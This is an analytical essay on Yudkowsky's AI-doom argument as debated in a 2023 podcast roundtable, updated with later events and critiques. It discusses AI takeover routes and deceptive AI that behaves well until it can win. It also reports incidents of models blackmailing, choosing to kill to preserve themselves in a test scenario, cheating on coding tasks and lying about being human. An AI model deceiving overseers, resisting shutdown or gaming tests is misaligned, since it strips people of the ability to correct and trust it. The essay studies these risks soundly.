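# Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for AI doom in the Coleman Hughes roundtable

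## The 2023 roundtable and the steps of the argument

Conversations With Coleman's *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023) is a podcast discussion about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. It runs for about an hour and a half and came out on 28 July. The host, Coleman Hughes, had recorded it some weeks earlier with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson. GPT-4, then a few months old, was the newest large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write text of its own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Much of the conversation was about what GPT-4 could and couldn't do. Aaronson published a transcript that summer in a blog post, also titled *Will AI Destroy Us?*. He had GPT-4 tidy the automatic subtitles and corrected the result himself, so the wording is close to what was said but not exact.

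Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on AI safety for two decades. He thought a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is a prominent critic of large language models. He expected badly controlled AI to cause "mayhem" but thought extinction unlikely. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave at OpenAI to work on safety. He called himself "pretty agnostic" about almost everything beyond the claim that AI would transform civilisation, and he was encouraged that researchers finally had powerful AIs to experiment on. Hughes, who writes essays for Quillette and elsewhere, mostly asked questions, but he also argued that intelligence comes in many kinds and grows by degrees.

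A neural network, the kind of program behind GPT-4, turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with an enormous collection of numbers. *Training* sets those numbers. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this a huge number of times. Engineers don't write the rules by which the finished network answers, and even if they print out every number, they may not know what it will do.

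*Alignment* means making an AI want what its makers intend, so that it still acts as intended when nobody can check or stop it. Hughes distinguished this from the everyday sense in which smartphones and social media are misaligned with people's interests. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and added that he would favour going ahead and taking the gains if someone could guarantee that AI would do no more harm than social media. He was worried about *superintelligence*, an AI much better than humanity at every kind of thinking that matters, including science, strategy and persuasion.

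### The argument

Hughes opened by asking why AI was going to destroy us when ChatGPT seemed so nice. Yudkowsky's answer, with what he added later in the hour, comes to six steps:

1. AI capabilities keep advancing. As long as the latest model hasn't killed everyone, engineers will build a stronger one, and Yudkowsky saw "no obvious blocking point".
2. Nobody understands these systems. They are "grown more than built", and what comes out of training is a mass of numbers that no one can decode.
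3. So nobody can choose what they want. Training yields an AI with goals of some kind, but its makers cannot pick which.
4. An AI far smarter than humanity, and indifferent to it, kills everyone in the course of getting something else.
5. The first serious failure is final. On the first critical try, meaning the first attempt to align an AI that is able to kill everyone if the attempt fails, a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it.
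6. Therefore halt. Governments should agree on a worldwide, enforced ban on training AI systems above a set level of power.

Marcus asked Yudkowsky whether annihilation was a certainty, a possibility or an unlikely possibility. "It's a certainty on the present tech", Yudkowsky replied. He still allowed some chance that his whole model was "just completely mistaken", citing Cromwell's rule, a maxim in probability theory against giving anything a probability of exactly zero or one unless logic settles it. His answer assumed a superintelligence that arrived tomorrow, made by the methods of 2023. Given fifty years and unlimited retries, he said, humanity would probably make it.

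Aaronson said that this confidence was the one point where he stopped agreeing with Yudkowsky, and Marcus said the same. Yudkowsky asked listeners to accept that someone who has thought about a problem for decades might end up with extreme probabilities, but he did not ask them to share his.

Despite their disagreements, all three guests thought that alignment was important and catastrophe possible, and none thought that GPT-4 was about to take over the world. Marcus agreed that no existing technology solved the alignment problem. He also said that "We don't have a plan" was the remark of Yudkowsky's that had struck him most lately.

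### The quarrel over GPT-4

None of the participants denied that AI capabilities would keep rising. They could not agree on how far GPT-4 had come, or on whether "how far" was the right way to describe its progress.

Hughes doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased. He compared it to artificial general athleticism, a machine better than LeBron James at basketball and better than the world's best at curling, soccer and archery. He thought its builders would have to develop each skill separately and then work out how to combine them in one robot. Marcus agreed that intelligence isn't a single thing. He considered the core of general intelligence to be dealing flexibly with unfamiliar problems, which he said GPT-4 did badly. Its training data included the rules of chess and a great many games, he said, but it never learned the rules. It could play about fifteen moves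 from memorised openings, then began making illegal moves as the game departed from its training data. Marcus also said that GPT-4 invented facts. A person can write someone's biography without making things up, he said, but "you really can't ask GPT to do that."

Aaronson gave the best answer to the athlete analogy. He granted that skill at mathematics, language and humour might have turned out to be unrelated, but said that isn't what happened. OpenAI had used one method to train GPT on most of the text on the open internet, and the resulting system could write code, which it wasn't designed to do, as well as solve high-school word problems and compose poetry. Training a basketball player, by contrast, doesn't produce a curler. GPT-4 also had more of this general ability than GPT-3, which had more than GPT-2. When asked to prove that there are only finitely many primes, GPT-3 produced a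 bogus proof, whereas GPT-4 replied that the claim is false. Marcus answered that GPT-4 could do all these things, "but none of them all that reliably well".

Yudkowsky agreed with Marcus on the facts. He thought GPT-4 was clearly dumber than a teenager and, on a broad range of problems, no better than a seven-year-old. Hughes objected that he would choose GPT over any smart 14-year-old for help with an op-ed. Yudkowsky replied that this was because Hughes would be doing all the parts GPT was bad at, just as people prefer a calculator to another person when they have a sum to do.

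He then said that this part of the conversation had no natural endpoint. He had already forecast that arguments over whether AI is still dumber than people would keep getting longer. At some point they would turn into a very long argument over whether AI is smarter, which would then get shorter until the answer was obvious. He suspected that everybody would die before this process ended, because along the way AI would become better than humanity at building the next AI.

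### What has happened since

One reader, David Chudzicki, immediately disputed Marcus's chess claim, commenting under the transcript that GPT-4 could play. But the claim was still partly true more than two years later. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best language model tested peaked at a rating of 758, about the level of an average online player, and the models that never won lost every game by making too many invalid actions or using up their turns. The paper contrasts this with such models' excellent scores in mathematics and programming, so their weakness at chess was a poor guide to their other abilities. Marcus's other example, general unreliability, faded faster, at least in programming. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates the change to November 2025, when new models made coding agents, which had often made mistakes, dependable enough for daily use.

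The roundtable's only exchange about a specific year was on language models inventing facts. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him very much if, in 2025, there were language models "that just don't make stuff up anymore". Marcus said it would surprise him.

Marcus was right. In September 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem persisted even in the best systems. They asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Part of their explanation is statistical. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The rest of their explanation is about incentives. Most tests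 give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to do well on tests end up with models that guess.

That November the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) released a test of hard factual questions that penalizes wrong answers, and found that the leading models were right only slightly more often than wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero.

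The results are better a year later. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for a version of Google's Gemini 4, and the next lowest are 11% and 14%. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of those it failed to answer correctly. A model can therefore do well by declining often, and the most accurate model, which gets 68% of the questions right, is not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. Yudkowsky was right that models would improve but wrong about when. The error does little to weaken his case, since he brought up made-up facts only as an example of a short-term problem that people might well solve while the superintelligence "still kills everyone because they weren't the same problem."

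The larger test of the first step came from mathematics. Aaronson had told the others that he had tried and failed to get original scientific insights out of GPT-4, and didn't know whether to feel disappointed or relieved. He said the better part of him wanted to see the great mysteries solved, including how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and "if it's to be by AI, then fine."

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, put it in its simplest form: the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what it would be if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, with an error never much larger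 than √*n*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library declared their "full confidence" (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

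Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to fall so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) records that just days earlier the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Nor was the result isolated, since Williams lists others from the six months before: a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, then the Navier–Stokes problem, which also carried a million-dollar prize, then about 700 significant results that OpenAI released at once. By comparison, the argument in 2023 had been about whether GPT-4 could follow the rules of chess.

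Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reaction in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that may soon reach it. He thought the methods should carry over to anything that one can definitely test, and "unfortunately that category includes 'make AI better at making AI'."

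In September 2024, Häggström notes, Marcus had accused someone at OpenAI of "misleading" people by holding out a proof of the hypothesis as a goal for AI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant general intelligence had arrived. A brilliant mathematician had steered the work for months. (Alpöge says that he found the promising direction and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".) The work also relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalise to much else.

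The two men agree more than they seem to, since both think the method works where a machine can check the answer. Marcus may well be right about the fields he lists where checking is hard, but AI research isn't among them. Much of that research is changing a program and measuring whether it scores better, which seems much closer to mathematics than to robotics. This field matters most for Yudkowsky's argument because his forecast depended on AI becoming better than people at building AI, and an AI that was bad at planning a wedding could still be very good at that. Williams leaves the question open.

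As for the forecast about the debate itself, both arguments are now under way. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) considered whether the Singularity had arrived and concluded that it had not yet, because human researchers still set the agenda. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This fits the long muddle in the middle that Yudkowsky described, but it is only weak evidence for him, since he gave no dates and any gradual overtaking would look much the same.

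Marcus's own forecast was even looser. He said in 2023 that AIs smarter than us would come in 10 years, or 50, or 100, or possibly a thousand. The earliest of those dates is 2033, so nothing has refuted the forecast, but his feeling that such AIs weren't "particularly close" is much harder to share now. The first step of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on a date, but it does require capabilities to keep growing with nothing to stop them. More than three years later, they have grown faster than most forecasters expected. A proof about prime numbers can't establish whether AIs will surpass people at strategy and persuasion, where no program can check the answer.

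## Why a superintelligence would want something else, and why that would kill people

Marcus was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AIs will surpass people at strategy, persuasion and everything else. "And then the question is, what are they going to do?" he asked, adding that he had never really understood why Yudkowsky thought they would annihilate us. Yudkowsky's answer rests on three premises: a capable AI will have goals, those goals won't be the intended ones, and an AI that is merely indifferent to people will still kill them.

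### Wanting and getting

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to have goals because "wanting things is an effective way of getting things." Training rewards results, and a network that steers towards a result and corrects itself when it drifts off course gets more of them than a network that doesn't. Training therefore favours such a network even if nobody set out to build something with goals. He cited humans as a precedent. Natural selection selected only for reproductive fitness, but it produced creatures who want many other things, because wanting those things correlated with having descendants among our ancestors.

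Marcus heard "a lot of anthropomorphization" in this. He said machines have objective functions (scores that the machine or its training process is designed to raise), but so far they haven't wanted anything beyond what people program them to do.

Part of this dispute is about the word "wanting." In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a book-length version of the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they use "wanting" to describe how a system behaves, whether or not it feels anything. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. MIRI makes the same claim more abstractly, writing that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented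 behavior." The charge of anthropomorphism doesn't apply to wanting in this sense.

But a system can want something in this thin sense, and pursue it brilliantly, while being harmless. Stockfish wants only to win its current game, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, wants to win in the same sense. Yudkowsky himself said at the roundtable that AlphaGo was "much more controllable than GPT-4". His argument requires an AI with goals about the wider world that outlast the task at hand. Some goals about the wider world seem likely, since companies are already trying to build agents that act on their own, and an agent that runs a business has to track what happens outside the computer. It is less clear whether such an agent would carry a goal of its own from one task to the next, and the example of chess programs doesn't settle the question.

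Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a newsletter's review of the book, describes an experiment in which models judged some work and were positive about 74% of the time. They then judged the same work again, with no memory of the first round, after a warning that positive judgments would result in "punishment". The figure dropped to 3%, even though the work hadn't changed. The reviewer concluded that the models were basing their answers on anticipated consequences, which isn't yet a goal but is "a gesture toward one". A more mundane explanation is that the warning also indicated which answer people wanted, and the models had been trained to give that answer.

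### What a thumbs-up can teach

Hughes asked whether GPT wasn't becoming more aligned every time a user told it whether an answer had helped. Aaronson replied that user votes do feed back into the system, but that a bigger step had come earlier, with RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline it works like this:

1. Engineers start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It may answer a question with more questions, or with racist invective if the internet would.
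2. People rate its outputs. For ChatGPT, hundreds of contractors looked at tens of thousands of examples and judged whether they were helpful, offensive or dangerous, as bomb-making instructions would be.
3. Usually a second network then learns to predict the ratings, so that it can score far more answers than people have time to read.
4. The model writes new answers, the second network scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

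The algorithm uses only the score. One network might refuse to explain how to build a bomb because it cares about the victims, and another because it has worked out what raters like. Both give the same answer and get the same score, so the algorithm treats them alike.

When Aaronson said that RLHF gave GPT-4 at least "a semblance of morality", Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed otherwise. He said that what makes a person press thumbs up is "a strictly factual question", and that anything smart enough can learn the answer from a limited amount of data. His default prediction for whether it would care was "obviously not." He argued that rewarding an AI for the answers its operators want may give it no incentive to do what they want where they can't see.

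Marcus agreed that RLHF was a fig leaf, but for nearly the opposite reason. He pointed to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, then explain it if someone found another way to ask. Marcus concluded that it had never understood why it shouldn't give the instructions. Aaronson thought many of these cases would be morally ambiguous even for a human, such as a request for help with a realistic play in which a character builds a bomb. Marcus replied that Hollywood screenwriters convey the flavour of bomb-making without the details.

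Yudkowsky thought jailbreaks showed only that GPT-4 was stupid. A smarter model would realise that operators who don't want it to give bomb-making directions in one language don't want it to give them in another either. "The AI that kills everyone will know the difference", he said. Marcus said that until then there was still a "catastrophe-level problem", such as an accidental nuclear war caused by misinformation and by mediocre systems with too much power. Yudkowsky shrugged. His case about superintelligence didn't depend on answering Marcus, though people living in the years before superintelligence might want a better answer.

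On Yudkowsky's account, jailbreaks should fade as models improve, but this shouldn't reassure anyone. His later use of jailbreaks as evidence is in tension with that account. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an online appendix to the book treats the alien way models behave under jailbreaks as a reasonable proxy for how a smarter AI would act in a new environment. If jailbreaks come from stupidity, they are weak evidence of what a clever AI would want. Barnett and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Mechanize, instead object that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to live in an environment that picks its inputs adversarially.

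Aaronson sided with neither explanation. He said that how well a system generalises outside its training data, and under what circumstances, is "one of the great open problems in machine learning". He objected that Yudkowsky was treating it as settled, but he didn't claim that RLHF would keep working outside the training data.

### Ice cream, upbringing and hard-coded rules

Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why training an AI to be nice might not work. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, but it produced humans who crave ice cream and Doritos. A taste for sugar and fat served our ancestors well enough, but it stopped leading people to good nutrition once there were supermarkets. In the same way, training an AI to be nice might instil some other trait that goes along with niceness during training but not afterwards.

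Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison. Natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a network, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine its behaviour. They think this is much closer to how a child learns, and that "you do get what you train for." Someone raised in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral, for example, will very probably agree.

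In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, S.K. objects that this fails for extramarital sex. It's a good counterexample because people who grow up in strict societies usually know the rule, and some break it when they think nobody will find out.

The critics are right that gradient descent is much more precise than natural selection. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, try clever test cases and make changes. So evolution is poor evidence about *how far* an AI's goals will be from the intended ones, but it does show that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants others. The comparison with upbringing is also flawed, because children are born with evolved drives, including, as S.K. points out, a drive to do what the group approves of. A network starts without such drives. It may pick up equivalents from human writing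 and ratings, or it may learn only to describe them.

Marcus wanted to avoid the problem by hard-coding values such as "don't do anything that will annihilate the human species". Yudkowsky answered, "We don't know how", and Marcus agreed. Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, so there is no line of code where this one could go. Marcus therefore considered hard-coding ethical values one of the most important projects there is, and the question for him was whether it would succeed before the smart machines arrived. He didn't think language models would lead to a way of doing it. He advised a talented 18-year-old to study neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, and look for a way to represent values there.

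Yudkowsky had tried something similar two decades earlier. One problem MIRI worked on was an agent with two utility functions (two ways of scoring outcomes) and a button that switches it from one to the other. In the obvious design, the agent expects to achieve less of its first goal once somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to stop them. If the designers add a reward for being switched, to make up the loss, and the reward is slightly too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. The agent should also build the same dependency on the button into any copy it makes of itself. Yudkowsky called this "a very basic problem in alignment theory" and said it was still open. The problem concerns idealised agents that maximise a score, which today's models may not resemble, but it suggests that hard-coding values would take more than a change of research priorities.

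### Does good behaviour count for anything?

If an AI that only knows what people want behaves just like one that cares, then good behaviour can't show which kind it is. Barnett and colleagues consider this argument a trick. Millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. If that doesn't count against the theory, they say, no observation could. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, since most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous.

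Yudkowsky has a partial defence, based on how evidence works. An observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under each theory. If a caring AI and a merely knowing one would each behave well in 99 conversations out of 100, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Those conversations therefore can't support the optimists either. We trust the colleague with the cookies because long experience of colleagues gives us starting odds, but the starting odds for AIs are in dispute.

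MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) bases its starting odds on the range of possible goals. It argues that most of them would be very bad for us, so it would be a fallacy to think that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones merely because we can't predict the specifics. That is true, but training doesn't pick goals at random, and a count of possible goals doesn't show how strongly training favours the good ones. In the comments on the essay, one participant wrote that "current AIs want to kill you now", then corrected this to say that they probably have alien values "which in the limit of optimization do not include humans." The corrected claim is more careful but much harder to test on existing AIs.

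The critics do have a good objection to the book's treatment of *bad* behaviour. Its online appendix lists six kinds of incident as evidence for "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, models that chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks. But if such failures make the theory more likely, fewer failures must make it less likely. S.K. notes that Yudkowsky had allowed "a decent chance" that companies would get chatbot-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Counting the failures as evidence while dismissing the fixes in advance protects the theory from contrary evidence.

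Barnett and colleagues also say that the listed behaviours are human rather than alien. One is the episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler", and they point out that Hitler was a real person. S.K. replies that no jailbreak was involved. The alleged cause was xAI's standing instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and hardly any human would respond to that by becoming MechaHitler. Whether the behaviour is called human or alien matters less here than the fact that a small change of instructions produced a large change of character that nobody had asked for.

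Comparisons of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, come closer to testing whether models learn what their makers intend or what training rewards. S.K. cites Spiral-Bench, on which the Chinese model Kimi K2 was the least sycophantic of the models tested. Its later training had relied on checkable tasks and self-critique rather than on pleasing people. The runner-up, an October 2025 version of GPT-5, was sycophantic more than twice as often. The result is weaker because the benchmark used Kimi K2 to test itself and because the models differ in many other ways. Taken at face value, the result supports both sides. OpenAI's published rules forbid flattery, so its models learned something it didn't intend. But a different reward seems to have produced a different character, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

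### Why indifference would be enough

In the first minutes of the roundtable, Yudkowsky named three ways a superintelligence could drive humans extinct. People take up space and resources that it could use for its own purposes. They might also build other AIs to compete with it, which gives it a reason to remove them even if it has no use for their land. Or it might build so many power plants that the Earth's surface becomes too hot for people to survive.

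The third route is overheating the planet. Nearly all the energy we or machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth sheds by radiating it into space at a rate that grows with the fourth power of temperature. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates as if it were at 255 kelvin. Warming it by 30°C would mean raising the heat it radiates by a factor of (285/255)⁴, or about 1.56, which would take roughly 68,000 extra terawatts from nuclear or fusion plants. Humanity uses about 20. This rough estimate omits feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would lower the requirement. Even so, an AI would need an industry thousands of times larger than ours to kill people this way, and it would have had to deal with us long before its industry grew that large.

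Yudkowsky answered some of Marcus's objections better than others. He did answer the complaint that he always assumed superintelligent machines would be "malicious and duplicitous", which Marcus said doesn't follow from their being very smart. Yudkowsky replied that they wouldn't want to destroy people as an end in itself, but would do whatever got them the most of what they did want, which wouldn't include human survival.

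The objection came back two years later, in Marcus's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Times Literary Supplement. Shortly before the roundtable's release, Marcus had told an interviewer that AI's existential threats might currently be "overblown", as The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023) reported. By 2025, his post announcing the review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, advised "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In the review, he granted that rogue AI is a real possibility, that alignment is unsolved and very hard, and that governments should worry more. But he took the book to claim that any AI smarter than people will inevitably seek to eliminate them, and objected that existing AIs have shown no malice. Yudkowsky had already answered this objection. Aaronson's blog post, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone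 Dies*, correctly describes the danger as an AI that kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with."

Marcus also argued in the review that the book's story of an AI takeover depends on so many improbable steps that it is very unlikely. Five steps with a 50% chance each have about a 3% chance of all succeeding. But the AI in the story keeps backup plans because it expects some to fail, and with fifty independent plans at 3% each, the chance that at least one works would be about 80%. Real plans wouldn't be independent, since the first visible failure would alert people, so the true chance could be almost anywhere between 3% and 80%.

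At the roundtable, Marcus said that most super-geniuses "aren't actually that effective" because they focus on other things. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant much smarter or just a little, then said that superintelligence comes from being good at organising and choosing one's own thoughts, so a mind that couldn't stay on a problem wouldn't qualify. This answers the objection that a genius may lack focus, but not the objection that it may lack the means to act. Kraus makes the second objection more forcefully, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap language models could read everything a stronger AI writes. There may also be billions of other capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity wouldn't know how to steer those AIs either, which depends on the second premise.

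Marcus said that it's hard to kill an entire species, because some people would be safe at the poles and others would respond differently to a pathogen. Yudkowsky never answered the point about polar survivors. Marcus's argument is strong against a single attack but weaker against an AI that keeps taking land and energy, and a polar station lasts only as long as its supplies. Still, a few thousand people on the ice can't build a rival AI and have little that it needs. For everyone to die, the AI must either hunt down the last survivors or keep expanding until it uses the whole planet.

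For Yudkowsky's conclusion to follow, the AI must also have no concern for people, or almost none. Yudkowsky hopes humanity will colonise every galaxy within reach, and the Earth is a tiny fraction of that. An AI with the same reach and even a slight wish to keep people alive could spare them and give up almost nothing. Their lives might not be good, since in one of the possible futures Aaronson listed the AI keeps us as pets, but they wouldn't be extinct. It is therefore not enough for the AI's values to be somewhat wrong.

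Yudkowsky never said that a superintelligence had to be like this. When Hughes asked about one that wanted us "as happy as possible", Yudkowsky replied that it would wire up everyone's pleasure centres. Hughes said he meant something more like a parent's concern for a child, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too. He said people could probably build a superintelligence to do anything they could coherently describe if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of the simple ideas that turn out to work. They could even tell it to examine their own minds and work out what they had meant to want. The trouble, he said, is "doing it in real life" and "on the first try".

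## Why alignment has to work on the first try

Yudkowsky had already explained what he meant by "the first try" in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. The first critical try comes when an AI first reaches what he calls a dangerous level of intelligence, at which an unaligned AI would kill everybody on Earth. An AI could be this dangerous without being put in charge of anything, if it could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself, or if it could manipulate the people it talks to.

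Yudkowsky argues that if the first critical try at aligning AI fails, everyone will die, including the engineers who would need to learn from the failure. This is a stronger claim than that early mistakes will do serious harm. When some of the first jet airliners broke up in mid-air, everyone on board died, but engineers were still alive to study the wreckage and build safer planes.

Yudkowsky writes that he would settle for a powerful AI that did something hugely useful with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also sees a deadline, because he expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.

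Marcus disputed "the first try part". He expected more than one shot, and suggested keeping an AI in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and thinking about how widely to distribute it. Aaronson could imagine a world that got only one try, and said that in that world "we're screwed". Marcus agreed with that, but both men disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether we live in such a world.

They probably conceded too much. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since if the water were deadly poison, you wouldn't survive to learn from the mistake. We drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions where failure does little harm. Having one try is a disaster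 only if failure is likely and practice can't make it unlikely.

Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who ran the Alignment Research Center, made much the same distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's essay. He accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try but thinks people can learn from failures before it. He says Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on that try with being unable to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky's essay does allow for learning from weaker AIs, so the two disagree over how much of it will carry over. Yudkowsky expected too little to carry over, mainly because capabilities may jump too fast for anyone to keep up and because a clever enough AI will behave well until it can win.

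### Sudden or gradual

The best precedent for a jump in AI ability is the board game Go. In *The Problem*, MIRI points out that within a year AI went from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started out knowing nothing about the game and could beat every human after three days of training, without seeing any human games. MIRI expects a similar jump in general intelligence, because developers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, and because an AI that improves itself gets better at improving itself. Yudkowsky adds that a sharp gain could break many safeguards at once, leaving no time to repair them one by one.

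Hughes thought this treated a gradual change as a sudden one. No single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one who isn't. Similarly, he said, we should first see an AI that is only a bit more intelligent than us and could perhaps kill five people. People would then step in and work out how to stop the next one.

So far capabilities have risen more as Hughes described. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc (2026) went through Yudkowsky's essay point by point and found that the sharp gain hadn't arrived, although AI companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. On this view, alignment methods only have to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model, rather than from GPT-3 all the way to GPT-5.4.

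Danger can rise suddenly even when capability rises smoothly. A child who grows steadily can't reach the biscuit tin for years, and then one week she can. One commenter on lc's review imagines that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 both seem harmless, but GPT-6.2, which is no bigger a step than the others, fakes its tests and escapes.

Clara Collier, one of Yudkowsky's sharper critics, argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the claim that we get only one shot depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, she says, we get more than one shot. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. He is right that a threshold is enough to produce a first critical try, but speed matters a great deal to whether people can prepare for it, as Collier says. She also complains that the 2025 book barely defends its assumption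 about speed.

AI progress can also be gradual but too fast for alignment researchers to keep up. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, uses a November report by the evaluation group METR on how far Anthropic has automated its own AI research. By one extrapolation from that report, AI is already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027*, a scenario considered extreme, had predicted for March 2027. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence is now early 2028. If that's roughly right, each step may be small, but researchers may have only weeks to study it.

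### Biding its time

Yudkowsky's second reason applies even without a jump. At some point, he said, an AI is smart enough to know "not to play its hand early". If it expects to become more powerful while keeping its goals, it does best by cooperating until it thinks it can beat humanity. Until then, people see only good behaviour. He allowed that an AI that expected its successors to have different goals might instead bid for power early, or even tell people not to build them.

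Yudkowsky applied Hughes's reasoning to theft. If it worked, he said, nobody would ever steal money on a large scale, because you could hand people five dollars, see who stole it, and trust everyone else with a billion. Aaronson replied that anyone who stole a billion had probably been dishonest earlier in life and got away with it. Hughes added that small frauds lead people to build the systems that stop large ones.

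Both sides of the argument about thieves have a point. Trusting someone with five dollars is a useless test of whether they would steal a billion, since a thief who hopes to be trusted with the billion will leave the five dollars alone. But few thieves start out as experts, and beginners get caught. So it matters whether AIs go through a stage when they deceive people clumsily enough to be caught. There was already some sign that they do. In tests before GPT-4's release, a worker it had hired asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 said no and claimed to be visually impaired.

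Marcus thought researchers could study deception in advance, perhaps by looking at sociopaths, who are often very bright. Yudkowsky asked what strategy an honest person with an IQ of 70 could invent to outwit a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus said the comparison wasn't fair because plenty of people with an IQ of 150 could work on the problem together.

Christiano objects that training would weed out an AI that was lying in wait, since training keeps rewarding impressive results. This is a good argument against an AI that hides its abilities, but it doesn't address one that does excellent work and hides only what it wants. His better point is that researchers can deliberately produce deceptive AIs while AI is still weak, and learn to fix them. Yudkowsky had also considered this in his essay, and thought it would help only if researchers foresaw all the really dangerous problems, reproduced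 them early, and found solutions that still worked on a much smarter AI.

### What passing a test is worth

Marcus proposed a test for the AIs of the day. People had rigged up malicious versions of GPT-4, and he said that until developers could control those, maybe they shouldn't build GPT-5, or at least not GPT-6. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could pass and still wipe out humanity, because eventually it would know which answer the testers wanted. Marcus agreed that passing wouldn't be enough, but he wanted the test as a place to pause.

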